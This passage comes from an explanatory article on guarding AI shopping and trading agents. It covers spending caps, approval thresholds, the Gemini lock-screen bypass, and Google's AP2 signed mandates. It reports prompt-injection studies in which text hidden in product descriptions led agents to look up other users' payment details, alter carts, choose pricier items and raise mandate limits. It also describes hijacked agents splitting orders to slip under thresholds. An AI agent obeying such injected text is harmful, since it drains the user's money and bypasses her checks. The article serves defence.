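Small fraudulent payments are hard to stop with a spending cap because a useful cap has to allow payments of that size. If Helen lets her agent spend $20 a day, it could pay six fake $3 fees every day, and she would lose $540 in a month without the agent ever reaching the cap. A list of approved recipients would block the fees, but she would have to approve each new shop before the agent could buy from it. The agent must not be able to add names to the list, or an attacker could have it add his own.

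Delays make the most sense for crypto transfers, which nobody can reverse. A one-day wait would give Helen time to cancel a transfer to a stranger, but the same wait on a stock sale could cost her money if the price fell.

Revoking an agent's access works only if someone notices a problem. *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases* (Alger, 2026) quotes Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace, who warns that a hijacked agent's activity may look like the user's own because the agent works through access the user granted. A notification after every trade would help, but the user may ignore it if the agent trades often.

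### Approvals above $500

Suppose Helen's dedicated account holds $5,000 in cash, and her broker asks for approval only when an order exceeds $500. A hijacked agent tries to buy $3,000 of an obscure stock. A single $3,000 order needs Helen's approval, but ten $300 orders all go through without it. The agent could spend the whole $5,000 this way.

A daily limit largely fixes this. The broker adds up the orders that Helen has not approved and requires approval for any order that would take the day's total above $500. Only the first $300 order goes through without her approval. The second would raise the total to $600, so it and the other eight wait.

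An attacker who knows the rule could make the agent spend the full $500 each day without approval. Spending $3,000 would take six days, and emptying the $5,000 account would take ten. The daily limit gives Helen time to notice, but it doesn't protect her if she never looks at the account.

The broker has to count carefully:

- It should count an order when it arrives. If it waits until the order fills, ten orders sent at once might all pass before the total changes.
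- It should use a rolling 24-hour period. With a limit that resets at midnight, the agent could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.
- It should count sales as well as purchases, or a hijacked agent could sell everything Helen owns. She would then have to approve her own request to sell $1,000 of her largest holding, which seems a small price for the protection.

Helen could instead require approval for every order. She would then see all ten $300 orders, and rejecting one might lead her to disconnect the agent. But she would also have to approve every routine trade, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that she would pay less attention as the prompts added up. With a threshold and a daily limit, she would have fewer and larger decisions to review.

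### Every route has to pass through the check

A permission fails if the agent can take the same action by another route. In July 2026, Google was working on a fix for a flaw that let anyone holding a locked Android 16 phone use Gemini to send text and WhatsApp messages without the PIN. *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) summarises The Register's reporting on the flaw.

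If the owner had disconnected Gemini from the messaging app, the phone normally asked for the PIN before sending a message. A flaw let an intruder skip the PIN with a particular combination of touches. The intruder could then reconnect Gemini to other apps that the owner had disconnected, again without the PIN, and those connections remained after the owner unlocked the phone.

The attack required physical access to the phone, so it would not work over the internet. Google told The Register that a fix would start reaching phones that week. But people had been finding similar ways around the lock screen through Gemini since September 2025, and Google has to check each new way to start or connect the assistant.

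The same problem could undermine Helen's $500 threshold. If the broker applies it only to the connection for agents, a phone agent can avoid it by opening the ordinary trading app and tapping the buttons as she would. An agent can also bypass a gateway if it can connect to the broker directly. The broker could apply the threshold to every order, but this would also interrupt Helen's own trades. She would do better to keep her phone agent out of the trading app.

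### What a signed payment mandate proves

When an agent buys something, the shop and the bank need evidence that the user authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain the current version, which Google released in April 2026. If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

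1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final checkout with its items and prices.
2. Software computes a digest, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the checkout. It puts the same digest in a mandate for the purchase and a mandate for the payment.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the user what she is authorising. When she agrees, the system signs both mandates.
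4. Her payment provider checks the payment mandate, and the shop checks the purchase mandate. If everything matches, the payment goes through.

Changing the price after signing also changes the digest, so the checks fail. If the user will be away, she can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted shops. The agent then signs each purchase with its own key, and the shop and payment provider check the purchase against her limits. Each signed purchase is valid only once, and repeat purchases must stay within any total budget she has set.

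The signature proves that someone with an authorised key approved exactly this content, but not that the user understood it or that it matches her request. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes Mastercard's related scheme, Verifiable Intent, as creating a record for settling disputes after a purchase, which means it can't prevent a bad purchase.

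The first security test of AP2, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), showed that injected text could influence a shopping agent's choices even though the signatures were valid. That test used only ten trials of one shopping task. Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google's sample software for the current version, using text that a dishonest shop could put in its product descriptions. In 90% of 50 runs, the text got the agent to look up another user's payment details. In 56% of 50 runs, it corrupted the cart, for example by adding an item or changing a price. In 73.3% of 90 runs, the agent chose a more expensive product because of a false claim, such as that the cheaper one was no longer available.

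These rates describe inexpensive Gemini models and attacks that the researchers had improved over several rounds. The sample software for when the user is present also set no limits on price or recipient. Claude Opus 5 chose the more expensive product in only 1.2% of runs. But the false claim also worked on Google's consumer assistant in all 12 trials where the assistant read it on a web page. The assistant rejected the same wording all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat. In this test, the assistant only recommended products and did not buy them.

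Louck and colleagues then checked which corrupted purchases AP2's optional limits would have stopped. A list of permitted recipients rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling allowed all 597 purchases with an unwanted extra item, because the total had not changed. Comparing the cart with the products the agent had displayed would catch those items.

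This comparison can't detect the false claim about availability, because the more expensive product is real and the shop charges the advertised price. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user whenever she has not set a budget and the agent chooses a more expensive match. Their rule flagged all 68 successful attacks they checked. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product without a budget, but none of the eight made with a budget. Setting a budget avoids the interruptions, but the agent can then spend more than necessary within that budget.

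A user can also approve a higher limit than she intended. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The shop claims that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and a faulty update has weakened the agent's check on such claims. The agent writes an $80 limit into the mandate and leaves out the list of permitted recipients. The screen shows both changes as normal allowances for checkout, and the user accepts them. The shop then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

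Aviv and colleagues ran this test on their own system because no complete public AP2 service was available, so the result is not evidence that anyone has lost money this way. They recommend that the approval screen reject any ceiling above the user's stated limit. Software would then catch the extra $30 even if the user missed it.
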